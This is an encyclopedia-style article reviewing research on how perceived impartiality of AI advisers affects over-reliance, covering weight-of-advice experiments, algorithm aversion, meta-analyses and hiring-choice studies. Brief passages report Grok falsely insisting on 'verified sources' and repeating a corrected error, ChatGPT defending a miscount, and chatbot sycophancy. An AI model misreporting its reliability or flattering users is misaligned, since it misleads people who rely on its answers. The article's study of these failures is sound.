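# Perceived impartiality and over-reliance on AI advice

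## What over-reliance, impartiality and advice-taking mean

Over-reliance on AI advice means accepting wrong advice when one's own judgment, or a check, would have done better. Researchers have proposed many causes, including misplaced trust, lack of time and the fluent, confident tone of chatbots. Another possible cause is perceived impartiality, the user's belief that the source has no stake in the outcome and favours no party. This belief may be false, and even an impartial adviser can be inaccurate. Research on the subject draws on experiments about how people use advice, which are much older than chatbots, on studies of what makes media credible, and on recent work with generative systems (models that compose new text, such as those behind chatbots).

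Michigan Public's *He said, she said, it said* (2025) gives an everyday example. A reporter who had quarrelled with her boyfriend, David, thought a "seemingly neutral AI" might mediate without human baggage, so she recorded one of their conversations and asked ChatGPT about the transcript. The answer described her as the partner doing the emotional labour, which David thought was a cliché. She asked again, hoping for more balance, but the answer was much the same. She got a reply she recognised as accurate only after she told the chatbot to avoid blame and asked what was missing on her own side. According to that reply, David had been cooking when she worked late and putting his own work aside for her.

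By her own later account, the early verdicts were lopsided, but a verdict on a lovers' quarrel can't be checked against a known answer in the way that a claim about a photograph's origin can. In August 2025, users of X asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, where a picture of an emaciated girl came from. Grok identified her as Amal Hussain, seven, in Yemen in October 2018. *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025) reported that she was in fact Mariam Dawwas, nine, and that an AFP photographer had taken the picture in Gaza City that same week. When challenged, Grok replied that it based its answers "on verified sources"; it later conceded the error, then repeated it the next day. Meanwhile, a French lawmaker who had posted the photograph was accused of spreading disinformation. The German broadcaster DW documented a similar case, in which Grok placed another picture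 of a Gazan girl in Iraq in 2014 and many users repeated the answer as proof that the image was a lie.

The reporter chose her adviser for its neutrality, and the users of X got a plainly false answer from Grok. Neither report on the photographs records why people asked Grok rather than somebody else. Much of the difficulty of the subject lies in showing that the wish for a neutral adviser, which motivated the reporter, also leads people to believe false answers like Grok's.

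### Four properties behind "it has no side"

People who call a chatbot neutral may mean that it has any of four properties. An adviser has no stake if it neither gains nor loses from the outcome. It treats cases alike if it gives the same answer to the same facts, whoever the parties are and whoever is asking. It is free of systematic bias if its errors, over many cases, do not tend in one direction. It is accurate if its errors are few and small. Impartiality here means having no stake and favouring no party, so an impartial adviser may still be inaccurate.

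Having no stake in the outcome, treating everyone alike, being free of systematic bias and being accurate are separate properties. A bathroom scale that adds two kilos to every reading has no stake in anyone's weight and treats everyone alike, but it is systematically biased. If its errors instead ranged up to ten kilos, equally often in either direction, it would have no systematic bias but would be nearly useless. A mechanic who recommends new brakes has an obvious stake in the recommendation and may well be right.

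In ordinary talk, people can move from thinking an adviser is impartial to assuming it is well informed. Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *I had nobody to turn to*, surveyed 73 people, most of them LGBTQ+, about asking chatbots questions about health and relationships. One respondent, who lives in a rural and religious area, would feel more comfortable asking "an unbiased, non-judging chatbot" than a person who might be biased, and also expected better information from it. That inference has some basis, since a prejudiced neighbour may well give bad information, but good information also requires knowledge, and an adviser can lack both prejudice and knowledge. Hobbs and colleagues sort comments about a chatbot's knowledge, partiality and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with or approve of the user regardless of merit) into separate themes. The sample is small and unrepresentative,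 so it illustrates the inference but doesn't measure how common it is.

An impartial adviser can be less accurate than a biased one. Suppose an adviser rules on 100 disputes between tenants and landlords, where each side is in the right in 50. It decides 30 of each side's good cases correctly, so it finds for each side 50 times, 30 rightly and 20 wrongly. It favours neither side, but it is wrong in 40 of the 100 disputes. A second adviser leans towards landlords, deciding all 50 of their good cases correctly but only 40 of the tenants', so all ten of its errors hurt tenants. Tenants with good cases still do better with the second adviser, winning 80% of the time instead of 60%, because it is so much more accurate.

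Real chatbots need to be checked for each property separately, including whether they treat cases alike. *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), a study of young adults in the United States, observes that in a private quarrel the chatbot usually has only the user's account to go on. An adviser that has heard only one party will tend to side with that party, even if it has no favourites. In *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026), couples who used a chatbot together described it as a neutral facilitator, and one participant contrasted its impartiality with the biases of human mediators. The word "impartial" is applied to both arrangements, though only joint use gives both partners a hearing.

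The reporter's case is harder to diagnose, because she uploaded a transcript with both voices in it. Sycophancy would explain why the model sided with her, since she was the one asking, but so would a systematic bias. Myra Cheng, an AI researcher at Stanford University, told her that the models learn from material full of cultural stereotypes, including the one that women do most of the emotional labour. If David had uploaded the same transcript as his own, a merely sycophantic model would have sided with him, while a model that had learned the stereotype would still have sided with her.

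Some errors can occur without bias. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, describes a viral video in which ChatGPT miscounts the letter e in a word and then defends the count, though nobody has a stake in the answer. Political bias is at least a possible explanation for Grok's errors, and a researcher in technological ethics whom Orsini and Mahieddine interviewed thought its biases were highly aligned with Musk's ideology. But placing the photograph of Mariam Dawwas in Yemen does not seem to depend on Musk's influence, because Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, made the same mistake, even though its training material includes AFP's own articles.

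### Measuring how far people follow advice

To study deference, experimenters need a number for it. The standard design, which Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, take from work by Sniezek and Buckley published in 1995, goes as follows. A participant makes a first estimate of some quantity, sees a piece of advice, and then gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is how far the participant moves towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the advice and the first estimate:

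weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Say a participant guesses that a jar holds 140 sweets. The advice is 180, and she settles on 160. She has moved 20 of a possible 40, so the weight is (160 − 140) / (180 − 140) = 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it fully. Some people overshoot the advice, which gives a weight above 1, or move away from it, which gives a weight below 0. Logg and colleagues set these values to 1 and 0 respectively. If the first estimate equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined.

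The weight does not depend on the true number of sweets. It is 0.5 whether the jar holds 170, in which case the participant has cut her error from 30 to 10, or 130, in which case she has raised it from 10 to 30. The weight measures how much she deferred to the advice, and only a comparison with the true number can show whether deferring was wise.

The design is useful for studying advice from machines because researchers can vary the source label, which tells participants who produced a message, while keeping the message the same. In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, everybody judged a person's weight from a photograph and received the advice "163 pounds". Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others read that it came from people. Because the advice was identical, if one group relied on it more than the other, the difference must come from what participants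 inferred from the label.

The design fits chatbots imperfectly. A chatbot's answer is often several paragraphs long, right in some places and wrong in others, and a user who asks because she doesn't know the answer has no first estimate to revise. When people choose between options, experimenters can count how often they switch to the adviser's recommendation, which is a cruder measure but serves the same purpose.

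### Appreciation, aversion and the machine heuristic

Logg and colleagues coined the term algorithm appreciation for a tendency they found in most of their experiments, where people gave the same advice more weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm rather than a person. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to give an algorithm less weight than a person, especially after seeing it err. The term comes from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, whose participants turned away from a forecasting algorithm after watching it make mistakes, even though it still outperformed the human alternative. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants who had not yet seen the algorithm perform either preferred it or were indifferent. The paper therefore did not show a general distaste for algorithms, though later authors have often cited it as evidence of one. The two findings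 are compatible because the same person can favor an algorithm's advice at first and discount it after seeing a mistake.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion over contrary evidence. The term comes from research in the 1990s on automated aids in aviation, notably by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. Unlike algorithm appreciation, automation bias involves setting aside contrary evidence, such as an instrument reading.

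The machine heuristic is an attempt to explain why people defer to machines. It is the mental shortcut "it is a machine, so it is objective and exact", and it comes from Sundar (2008), *The MAIN Model*, a theory of how the features of digital media affect credibility. Sundar used it to interpret an earlier experiment he had run with Clifford Nass. Participants read identical online news stories and were told that news editors, the computer, other users or they themselves had selected them. They rated the stories as better when they believed the computer had chosen them than when they believed editors had. Sundar wrote that this was "probably" because people assume that a machine selects objectively and without ideological bias.

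This explanation is uncertain because Sundar proposed the heuristic after the fact and did not test it in that study. Participants' favourite source was other users, which he explained with a different shortcut, the bandwagon heuristic (if others think a story is good, so should I). The machine heuristic also combines objectivity and exactness, so evidence for it doesn't show which of the two persuades people. Sundar expected a human-like interface to weaken the heuristic, and chatbots converse like people. Experiments are needed to find out whether users still think of a chatbot as a machine in the relevant sense.

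### When reliance becomes over-reliance

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish over-reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is a state of mind. The distinction matters because people also rely on systems they half distrust, to save time or effort. Several respondents in the survey by Hobbs and colleagues used chatbots because they could not afford a professional. Ibrahim and colleagues also adopt Parasuraman and Riley's (1997) terms for two kinds of failure, misuse for excessive reliance on automation and disuse for insufficient reliance.

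Ibrahim and colleagues recount a clear instance of misuse, in which lawyers filed a court brief that unknowingly cited six cases that did not exist. The citations were hallucinations, which are false statements that a generative system presents as fact. Looking up the cases would have exposed them.

Heavy reliance differs from over-reliance and is often right. Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from one person, picked at random from a pool of 314, and others that it came from an algorithm based on the estimates of all 314. Someone advised by a single random person should give the advice a weight of about 0.5, averaging it with their own guess, since neither person has a claim to know better. If the advice is the average of 314 people's estimates, they should give it a weight of 1 and drop their own guess entirely. Participants gave the algorithm a weight of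 0.34, though copying its answer without a second thought would have been correct.

The same point holds for advisers that sometimes fail. Imagine 100 questions on which a person alone would be right 70 times and an adviser is right 90 times. Of the ten questions the adviser gets wrong, the person had at first answered four correctly. If she always follows the advice, she scores 90 and commits over-reliance four times. If she never follows it, she avoids those four errors but loses 24 correct answers and scores 70. She could score at most 94, if she could tell which four pieces of advice to refuse. A study that reports only how many wrong answers people accepted is therefore incomplete, since a person who rejects everything would do perfectly on that measure. A striking failure also doesn't settle whether asking was reasonable. Grok was wrong about the photograph, but in a test cited in *Fact-check?*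 (Wack and Warren, 2026), its verdicts agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

### From belief to error

The suspicion that perceived impartiality leads people astray rests on three claims: people believe that an AI adviser is impartial, this belief makes them defer to it more, and the added deference makes them accept errors they would otherwise have caught. Each claim can be true while the next is false. For example, someone may think a chatbot is completely impartial and still ignore its advice, while someone else may defer heavily to an adviser and benefit because it is nearly always right.

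Surveys and experiments in which people choose between a human and a machine to judge a case can show that people believe AI is impartial, but not that this belief changes what they do with advice. Source-label experiments do not show this either, because the label "algorithm" alters several beliefs at once. Participants may think the adviser is fairer, more exact or better supplied with data, and any of these beliefs could raise the weight of advice. To isolate impartiality, an experimenter has to change how neutral the source seems while holding its apparent competence and the advice itself fixed, then ask participants what they believed to check that the change registered.

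Showing that deference leads to error requires experiments in which some of the advice is wrong and the experimenters know which. These experiments need a comparison group that works without the advice, because people also make mistakes unaided. How much harm follows outside the laboratory depends on how often real systems err. If a chatbot is wrong on one question in ten, and users accept eight in ten of its wrong answers, they are misled on eight questions in a hundred. Whether that is worse than doing without the chatbot depends on how well they would have done alone.

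An experiment could in principle test the whole chain at once. It would give two groups the same chatbot with the same planted errors, but tell one group that it has no side and the other that an interested party made it. It would then ask both groups how impartial they think the chatbot is and count the wrong answers each group accepts. It would also have to count the correct answers each group rejects, since suspicion of an interested party may lead people to reject good advice along with the bad.

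## Advice-taking experiments: when people prefer an algorithm to a person

Experiments on algorithmic advice test whether people give advice more weight because they think a machine produced it. Logg and colleagues ran the best-known series, which started with a task that has a definite answer and then moved towards matters of taste. Participants first guessed a man's weight from a photograph. In the second task, they predicted where ten songs would stand in the coming week's Billboard chart. In the third, they read about a stranger and predicted how attractive, funny and enjoyable as a dinner companion the stranger would find a person in a photograph. Within each task, only the stated source of the advice differed.

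| Task | Participants | Human source on the label | Weight of advice, "algorithm" | Weight of advice, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 202 | Participants in an earlier experiment | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Chart positions of songs | 215 | 275 other participants | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 48 people | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| A man's weight, repeated | 102 | One other participant | 0.50 | 0.35 |

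When Logg and colleagues repeated the photograph task, they also let 52 further participants choose which of the two sources to hear from, and 39 (75%) chose the algorithm. The team also asked 119 researchers, many from the mailing list of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, to predict the result of the matchmaking experiment, and offered a prize for accuracy. On average, the researchers predicted that people would give the human advice more weight, by 0.14, but people gave the algorithm's advice more weight, by nearly as much.

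The researchers told participants very little about the algorithm. In the first experiment, they said it had run calculations on the estimates of earlier participants. Later, they said only that "an algorithm" had produced the estimate. In most of the experiments the algorithm was a simple average of other people's guesses, so both descriptions were true. When the researchers asked 226 people what an algorithm is, 42% described an equation or calculation, 26% a step-by-step procedure and 14% a formula or logic. None of the response categories concerned fairness or neutrality, although one person wrote that an algorithm should give the same result for the same input "exactly and consistently".

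Logg and colleagues did not measure perceived impartiality. They asked participants how confident they were, how hard they found the task, how well they handled numbers and how sure they were of knowing what an algorithm is, but not whether the adviser seemed fair or had anything to gain. The results also give some reason to doubt that impartiality explains the effect. An anonymous person guessing a stranger's weight has no stake in the answer, so an algorithm has no obvious advantage in neutrality on that task. Judgements about songs and romantic attraction leave more room for favouritism, since people have favourite singers and romantic types. If perceived impartiality were the main reason for the preference, labelling advice as coming from an algorithm rather than a person should matter more for songs and attraction than for body weight. The gap between the two labels was 0.15 for weight,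 0.16 for songs and 0.12 for attraction. These figures come from separate experiments with different participants, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### One's own estimate and one's own expertise

Two conditions weakened the preference. The first was a direct choice between the algorithm and oneself. Participants who revise a guess after receiving advice can settle on a number between their own and the adviser's, but Logg and colleagues removed that option in their third experiment. They told 403 people that they would estimate where a US state ranked for departing airline passengers, with a bonus for accuracy, and asked them to decide in advance whose estimate would determine the bonus. Of those choosing between the algorithm and another participant, 88% picked the algorithm, compared with 66% of those choosing between the algorithm and themselves.

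This time participants read a more flattering description of the algorithm, as a sophisticated statistical model that experienced transportation analysts had built using only information participants would also have. The two groups had almost the same confidence in the model, with average ratings of 3.80 and 3.72, but their confidence in the human alternative averaged 2.86 when it was themselves and 2.53 when it was a stranger. The share who preferred the model was 88% when the alternative was a stranger and 66%, still a majority, when it was themselves. This difference seems to reflect people's confidence in their own judgment rather than less confidence in the model.

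The second condition was professional experience. Logg and colleagues compared 301 people from an online panel with 70 professionals who worked on US national security and made forecasts at work more often than the panel did. Both groups guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then estimated the probability of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of that year, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The online panel gave more weight to advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals heavily discounted all the advice, whatever its label.

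The authors conclude that this stubbornness made the professionals less accurate. With human-labelled advice the two groups forecast about equally well, but with algorithm-labelled advice the lay people did better. Accuracy was measured by the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. If a forecaster gives an event a probability p and it happens, the score is 2(1 − p)². The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla, which is excellent, and 0.42 on Britain. It gave sanctions a 12% chance, and they came two days before the deadline, so it scored 2 × 0.88² = 1.55. The average over the three events was 0.68, which is worse than the 0.5 a person would get by answering "50%" every time. Three events are weak evidence for a general claim that ignoring algorithms makes forecasts less accurate. The professionals also differed from the online panel in more than expertise; for example, nearly all of them were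 men.

### After the algorithm errs

None of these participants had watched the algorithm work. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied what happens when people have seen an algorithm work, using five studies with 2,367 participants in all. In three studies, participants acted as admissions officers and used application data to predict how well past business-school students had done. In the other two, they ranked states by number of airline passengers, a task Logg and colleagues later borrowed. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information.

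In the first stage of a typical study, one group saw the model's forecasts next to the true answers, one made forecasts and saw the results, one did both, and a control group skipped the stage. Everyone then chose whether their cash bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's. In all four studies that varied this experience, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it was clearly the better forecaster. Human error was 15–29% larger than the model's in forecasts about the students and 90–97% larger in the airline rankings. Of the 741 people who saw both perform, 610 saw the model do better. In three of the four studies, people who saw both were still significantly less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen its results. Seeing a human's errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to choose the human.

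The confidence ratings follow the same pattern. In the first study, the control group rated their confidence in the model's forecasts at 3.04 on a five-point scale, while those who had watched only the model rated theirs at 2.49. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts fell less after they saw their results, and the drop was not statistically significant.

Inflated expectations were part of the problem. In the largest study, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six. People who had seen the model's forecasts still expected about 15. Someone who thinks a model is right most of the time has ample reason to defer to it, whether or not they consider it neutral.

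Dietvorst and colleagues came closer to measuring impartiality than Logg and colleagues did, though not by design. In four of the studies they asked participants to compare the model with the human on particular skills, using a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better). In all four, the model's largest advantage was in weighing information consistently, with averages between 2.05 and 2.49. Consistency is part of treating cases alike. But in the second study, where all 206 participants had watched both forecasters, they rated the model as more consistent and still tended to bet on themselves. Believing that a machine applies the same rule to everybody was evidently not enough to make them follow it. Participants thought humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, which may be why they forgave human errors more readily. The researchers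 did not ask about favouritism or having a stake.

The implications for over-reliance depend on whether people can see an algorithm's errors. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use an algorithm if they had not seen it fail. Their participants saw the right answer after every practice forecast. Someone who asks an AI for a fact she doesn't know and never checks the answer gets no such feedback, so nothing corrects her initial expectations.

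### Objective and subjective tasks

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, argue that deference depends on whether the task seems objective (involving measurable facts) or subjective (depending on opinion and intuition). According to the abstract of the underlying paper, their evidence comes from four online laboratory studies with over 1,400 participants and two field studies with over 56,000. One study compared advertisements for advice from a human and from an algorithm. For financial advice, 1.8% of people clicked on the human version and 1.6% on the algorithmic one. For dating advice, the figures were 2.1% and 0.5%.

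The same task can seem more or less objective depending on how it is described. In an experiment on predicting a stock index, Castelo and colleagues told some participants that prices follow numerical indicators and told others that feelings and intuition drive prices. Reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 under the numerical description and 0.22 under the intuitive one. This gap disappeared when participants had also read that algorithms can compose music, make art and understand emotions, with reliance at 0.36 and 0.40 under the two descriptions.

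Castelo and colleagues call a question "objective" if numbers can settle it, whereas in Sundar's machine heuristic the word describes an unbiased source. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* describes another advertisement, in which they promoted an algorithmic dating service by claiming that "objective, quantifiable data" are the best way to choose a partner. It drew more clicks than a neutral version. Readers could take the claim to mean that the service is unbiased or that arithmetic is useful in dating, and the second reading is closer to what the researchers intended. Competence could also explain their result on human-like abilities. Sundar expected a human-like interface to weaken the machine heuristic, but people relied more on algorithms with human-like abilities for the seemingly intuitive task, presumably because they thought those algorithms were better equipped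 for it.

The dating advertisements seem to contradict the matchmaking experiment, in which people gave more weight to the algorithm's view of romantic attraction, but the two situations differ in at least two ways. Participants in the experiment predicted Mike's or Julia's tastes with only their own accuracy at stake, while people who clicked on an advertisement were considering advice on their own love lives. The human source was also different, a group of study participants in the experiment and an adviser offering a service in the advertisements.

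### What the meta-analyses add

Individual experiments have found preferences in both directions, so several teams have pooled the results. They usually measure the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Here, a positive d means people favoured AI and a negative d means they favoured humans. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

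Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI when they see it as more capable than humans at the task and do not think the task calls for personal treatment. People preferred AI where both conditions held (d = 0.27, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37) and preferred humans otherwise (d = −0.50, −0.63 to −0.37). MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives forecasting stock trends as an example where conditions favour AI, and skin cancer as one where they do not. Patients often prefer a human doctor even to a more accurate AI, because they feel a doctor should understand their particular circumstances.

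Neither perceived capability nor an impersonal task is enough on its own for people to prefer AI. In a check reported in their supplement, Qin and colleagues removed eight outliers and split the results into four groups by these two conditions. People were averse to AI when it seemed capable but the task seemed personal (d = −0.43), and when the task seemed impersonal but AI seemed less capable (d = −0.47). When both conditions were met, results varied a good deal. The 80% prediction interval, the range in which four out of five new studies should fall, ran from −0.14 to 0.67, so a new study could still find mild aversion.

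The condition about personal treatment complicates the idea that impartiality attracts people to machines. Applying one rule to everybody is a virtue in a judge, but a patient who feels her case is unusual may see it as a defect in an adviser. The ratings Dietvorst and colleagues collected fit this reading. Participants thought humans were better than the model at treating each student individually, but not at treating each state individually.

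Qin and colleagues divide the evidence by condition, while Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, also give an overall average. Across 440 effect sizes and 76,142 participants, they find a small aversion to AI (d = −0.21). The prediction interval runs from −1.20 to 0.78, so the average is a poor guide to what any particular study will find. The aversion shrank from −0.47 in work published in 2010–2014 to −0.42 in 2015–2019 and −0.12 from 2020 on. Judgments of AI's competence improved most, reaching 0.02 in the latest period, which is indistinguishable from zero. Feelings about AI (−0.17) and behavioural responses (−0.19) remained slightly negative.

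Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, likewise found a small and decreasing reluctance, based on 287 effect sizes representing over 119,000 people. This agreement is weaker evidence than the totals suggest, because the teams searched overlapping literatures. Qin and colleagues pooled the experiments of Logg, Dietvorst and Castelo, among others. The teams also disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for physical robots than for disembodied algorithms, while Zehnle and colleagues found by far the worst response to robots (d = −0.83), though from only 13 effect sizes. Above all, the evidence is old by the standards of the technology, since the articles that Qin and colleagues list stop in 2022 and those of Zehnle and colleagues in 2023.

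People may also think well of AI without doing what it recommends. Qin and colleagues found weaker appreciation in behaviour than in attitudes. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, which summarises another meta-analysis, reports that people rated human and AI content about equally when they only had to judge it. When they also had to decide whether to take the advice, they generally preferred the human's recommendation, though less so if the matter had little personal relevance. For example, people rated health plans from AI as highly as human ones but were more likely to adopt a plan that a human recommended. Survey respondents who call AI advice sound or fair are only judging it, so their answers may not show whether they would take it.

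Zehnle and colleagues give a reason not to overstate the gap. In the 67 effect sizes based on actual behaviour, aversion was −0.14, compared with −0.23 for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If anything, both appreciation and aversion seem to shrink when researchers observe what people do instead of asking what they think.

### Conditions that raise or lower deference

Castelo and colleagues found a clear difference between objective and subjective tasks in their own experiments, but it is weak across the literature. Zehnle and colleagues calculate a d of −0.19 for objective tasks and −0.26 for subjective ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Qin and colleagues had 13 people rate 93 kinds of decision for how much logical reasoning and how much emotion each involves. They could not predict where people would prefer AI when they used these ratings in place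 of capability, personalization or both. Calling a task objective may therefore increase deference to AI mainly when it persuades people that a machine would be good at the task.

The evidence that people rely more on advice when a problem is hard is limited. In the first photograph experiment, Logg and colleagues found no correlation between how hard participants found the task and how much weight they gave the advice. Dietvorst and colleagues paid some participants for each forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, others only for forecasts within 5 percentiles, and a third group according to their average error. Participants with the 20-percentile target were the least likely to choose the model because they had more confidence in themselves than the other groups did (3.20 against 2.67). Their confidence in the model was about the same (2.84 against 2.73). The forecasting problem was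 the same for everyone, so this is only indirect evidence about hard and easy questions.

*Expertise.* Professional experience lowered the weight forecasters gave to any advice. In the photograph experiment, more numerate participants relied more on the algorithm (a correlation of 0.21), but numeracy made no significant difference to reliance on people. In the experiment with security professionals, those who said they were familiar with algorithms took less advice from both sources. Subject knowledge, numeracy and familiarity with algorithms may therefore have different effects, which studies will miss if they treat all three as "expertise".

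In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people deferred less to an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, but this does not always happen. Logg and colleagues cite earlier work by Jaap Dijkstra in which people agreed more with an argument when it came from an "expert system" than from a human, and still preferred the system after seeing it err. Learning that an AI performs as well as or better than a human reduces people's reluctance to rely on it but does not fully remove it. In the data of Zehnle and colleagues, d was −0.53 when the AI performed worse than the human, −0.23 when it performed equally well and −0.11 when it performed better. Logg and colleagues also cite a follow-up in which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its output.

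*The human alternative.* Differences in who the algorithm is compared with probably explain much of the apparent conflict between appreciation and aversion. Logg and colleagues compared the algorithm with ordinary participants, whereas about four-fifths of the effect sizes that Zehnle and colleagues collected use a human expert. The average d was −0.27 against experts and 0.01 against non-experts. It also matters whether the alternative is one's own judgment. Comparing two of their studies, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people bet on the model more often against another participant's forecasts than against their own. Logg and colleagues later found the same pattern within a single experiment. Whether a worried patient who turns to a chatbot can be said to prefer AI may depend on whether she would otherwise ask a doctor, a neighbour or nobody.

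These conditions do not explain every result. In a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Roberts used the same advice-taking design with investment decisions and 384 participants. Participants gave more weight to advice labelled as human, but closer analysis showed that they did so only when the advice was to invest less than they had first intended. The weight they gave to AI advice did not change with the size of the stakes or with whether they were deciding for themselves or for someone else.

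### Accuracy as a rival to impartiality

In most of these experiments, people estimate a single number or bet on a forecaster. The algorithm is fixed, usually competent, and unable to converse. Each of these features makes the results easier to interpret but limits how far they apply to chatbots. A person given an estimate of "163 pounds" can move part of the way towards it, but cannot partly accept that a court case exists. A fixed estimate also cannot explain itself, apologise or change when the user objects, all of which may affect how much the user defers.

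Over-reliance is hard to study when the advice is good. The man in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, one pound more than the advice, so participants who relied on the "algorithm" improved their guesses. If they made a mistake, it was relying on it too little, as did the people who knew that the algorithm's answer was based on 314 estimates. This algorithm appreciation is therefore not over-reliance, although the same readiness to defer would be harmful with a worse adviser. Experiments in which a chatbot gives wrong answers can test whether people reject bad advice in time.

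Perceived accuracy can explain nearly everything that perceived impartiality might. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 datasets on advice-taking in general. Of the features they examined, only information suggesting the adviser's quality independently predicted how much weight people gave to advice. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good quality. That range of 16 percentage points is about as large as the effect of the word "algorithm" in the experiments by Logg and colleagues, so the label could work simply by making the adviser sound better. Consistent with this, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and Gerstenberg (2022), in *Do humans trust advice more if it comes from ai?*, found that people's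 beliefs about AI's performance influence their trust in its advice.

Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded less favourably to algorithms in law and public safety (d = −0.45) and social welfare (d = −0.40) than in operations and management (d = −0.12). This pattern also fits poorly with the idea that people follow machines mainly because they are impartial, since one might then expect the most favourable responses where favouritism does most damage. These averages do not show that impartiality has no effect, because people may value it in a court or a benefits office and still object to a machine there for other reasons, such as the stakes or the wish for a hearing.

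## Do people believe machines are impartial? Surveys and choice experiments

Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022) asked participants whether they expected a human or a machine to be more impartial in hiring, a decision in which favouritism matters. Logg, Dietvorst and their colleagues never asked participants whether the adviser was impartial. The 119 participants in the 2022 study imagined applying for jobs at two companies. At one, an experienced human resources manager would use personal judgment to decide whether to hire them. At the other, an AI program would predict their suitability from large amounts of data. Participants then moved a slider towards −10 if they expected the manager to be more impartial, or towards +10 if they expected the program to be.

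The average answer was 4.18, well on the program's side. With a standard deviation of 5.20, the effect size is d = 0.81, which is large by the usual convention. This d measures how far the average lies from the neutral midpoint, so it is not comparable with the figures from the meta-analyses, which measure differences between two groups.

Even so, 76.7% wanted the manager to make the decision. Participants thought the manager gave them a better chance of getting the job (an average of −2.68, on the manager's side). One explained that "the machine doesn't take into account my charm". Of the 28 or so people who chose the program, 93% explained that they thought it was less biased than a human. That belief seems to have guided this minority's choice, but most participants apparently shared it and still chose the manager.

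Respondents used the slider to compare programs with recruiters, so someone who thinks recruiters are badly prejudiced and programs slightly less prejudiced would give a positive answer without thinking the program impartial. Claudy and colleagues accept this and conclude only that people think AI is closer to being impartial than humans are.

### Human judges with favourites

In a preregistered follow-up, Claudy and colleagues asked 369 people to choose between a human and a computer program for each of four decisions, on hiring, lay-offs, university admissions and loans. All participants read that the human preferred people with certain characteristics, such as a particular race, age or social class. Some read that they had those characteristics, some that they lacked them, and the rest that they did not know whether they had them. When the bias would help them, 63% chose the human, compared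 with 19% when it would hurt them. Among those who could not tell whether the bias would help or hurt them, 63% chose the program.

Claudy and colleagues told all participants that the program ignored demographic characteristics and judged on merit alone, so their study did not measure whether people believe machines are impartial. The participants' choices show that people who are given this belief act on it when they expect an impartial judge to treat them better than the alternative.

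In their last experiment, the researchers did not tell participants that the AI was impartial, so the result is a better guide to what people assume. They asked 318 people to imagine being a retail manager who is applying for a new post and can choose to be interviewed by the store's current manager or by an AI. Of those who read that people in their industry looked down on them, 41.4% chose the AI, compared with 19.3% of those who read that people respected them. The low-status group also said that impartiality had mattered more to their choice (4.03 against 3.74 on a five-point scale).

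Most people in the low-status role still chose the human interviewer, however. The story also changed more than the interviewer's likely prejudice, since these participants were more inclined to think that rival candidates had better qualifications and more experience than they did. An impartial interviewer would presumably notice those advantages too. Some participants may have chosen the AI simply because they would rather do badly in front of a machine than in front of a person.

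Choosing a judge also differs from taking advice. A judge, such as a recruiter, decides whether the participant gets something she wants, so she benefits from a bias in her favour. Advice slanted in her favour usually doesn't help her, because it doesn't change the facts. People who turned down an impartial recruiter might therefore welcome an impartial adviser. People can also ignore advice, whereas a job applicant can't overrule a recruiter. These experiments are good evidence that people think machines are more impartial than humans, but they provide little evidence about how that belief affects the use of advice.

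### Sharing out real money

Unlike the earlier experiments, in which participants had nothing to win or lose, Chugunova and Luhan's *Ruled by robots* (2024) used real payments. Participants, nearly all of them students, earned tokens by a coin toss, by counting zeros in a grid and by solving a puzzle from an intelligence test. The researchers then put them in pairs and asked each person whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute the pair's tokens. If the two disagreed, a random draw decided whose choice counted. Each of the 192 participants did this six times with different partners.

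The human was an uninvolved stranger who was paid a flat fee and told to "make a fair decision". The algorithm was based on a survey that asked 506 people how to divide the tokens fairly, and it chose each division with a probability equal to the share of respondents who had chosen it. For example, when one player had earned 100 tokens by counting and the other none, 76.48% of respondents had left the tokens alone, so the algorithm did the same with that probability. Players knew that the algorithm applied patterns from a survey of several hundred people, but not exactly how it worked.

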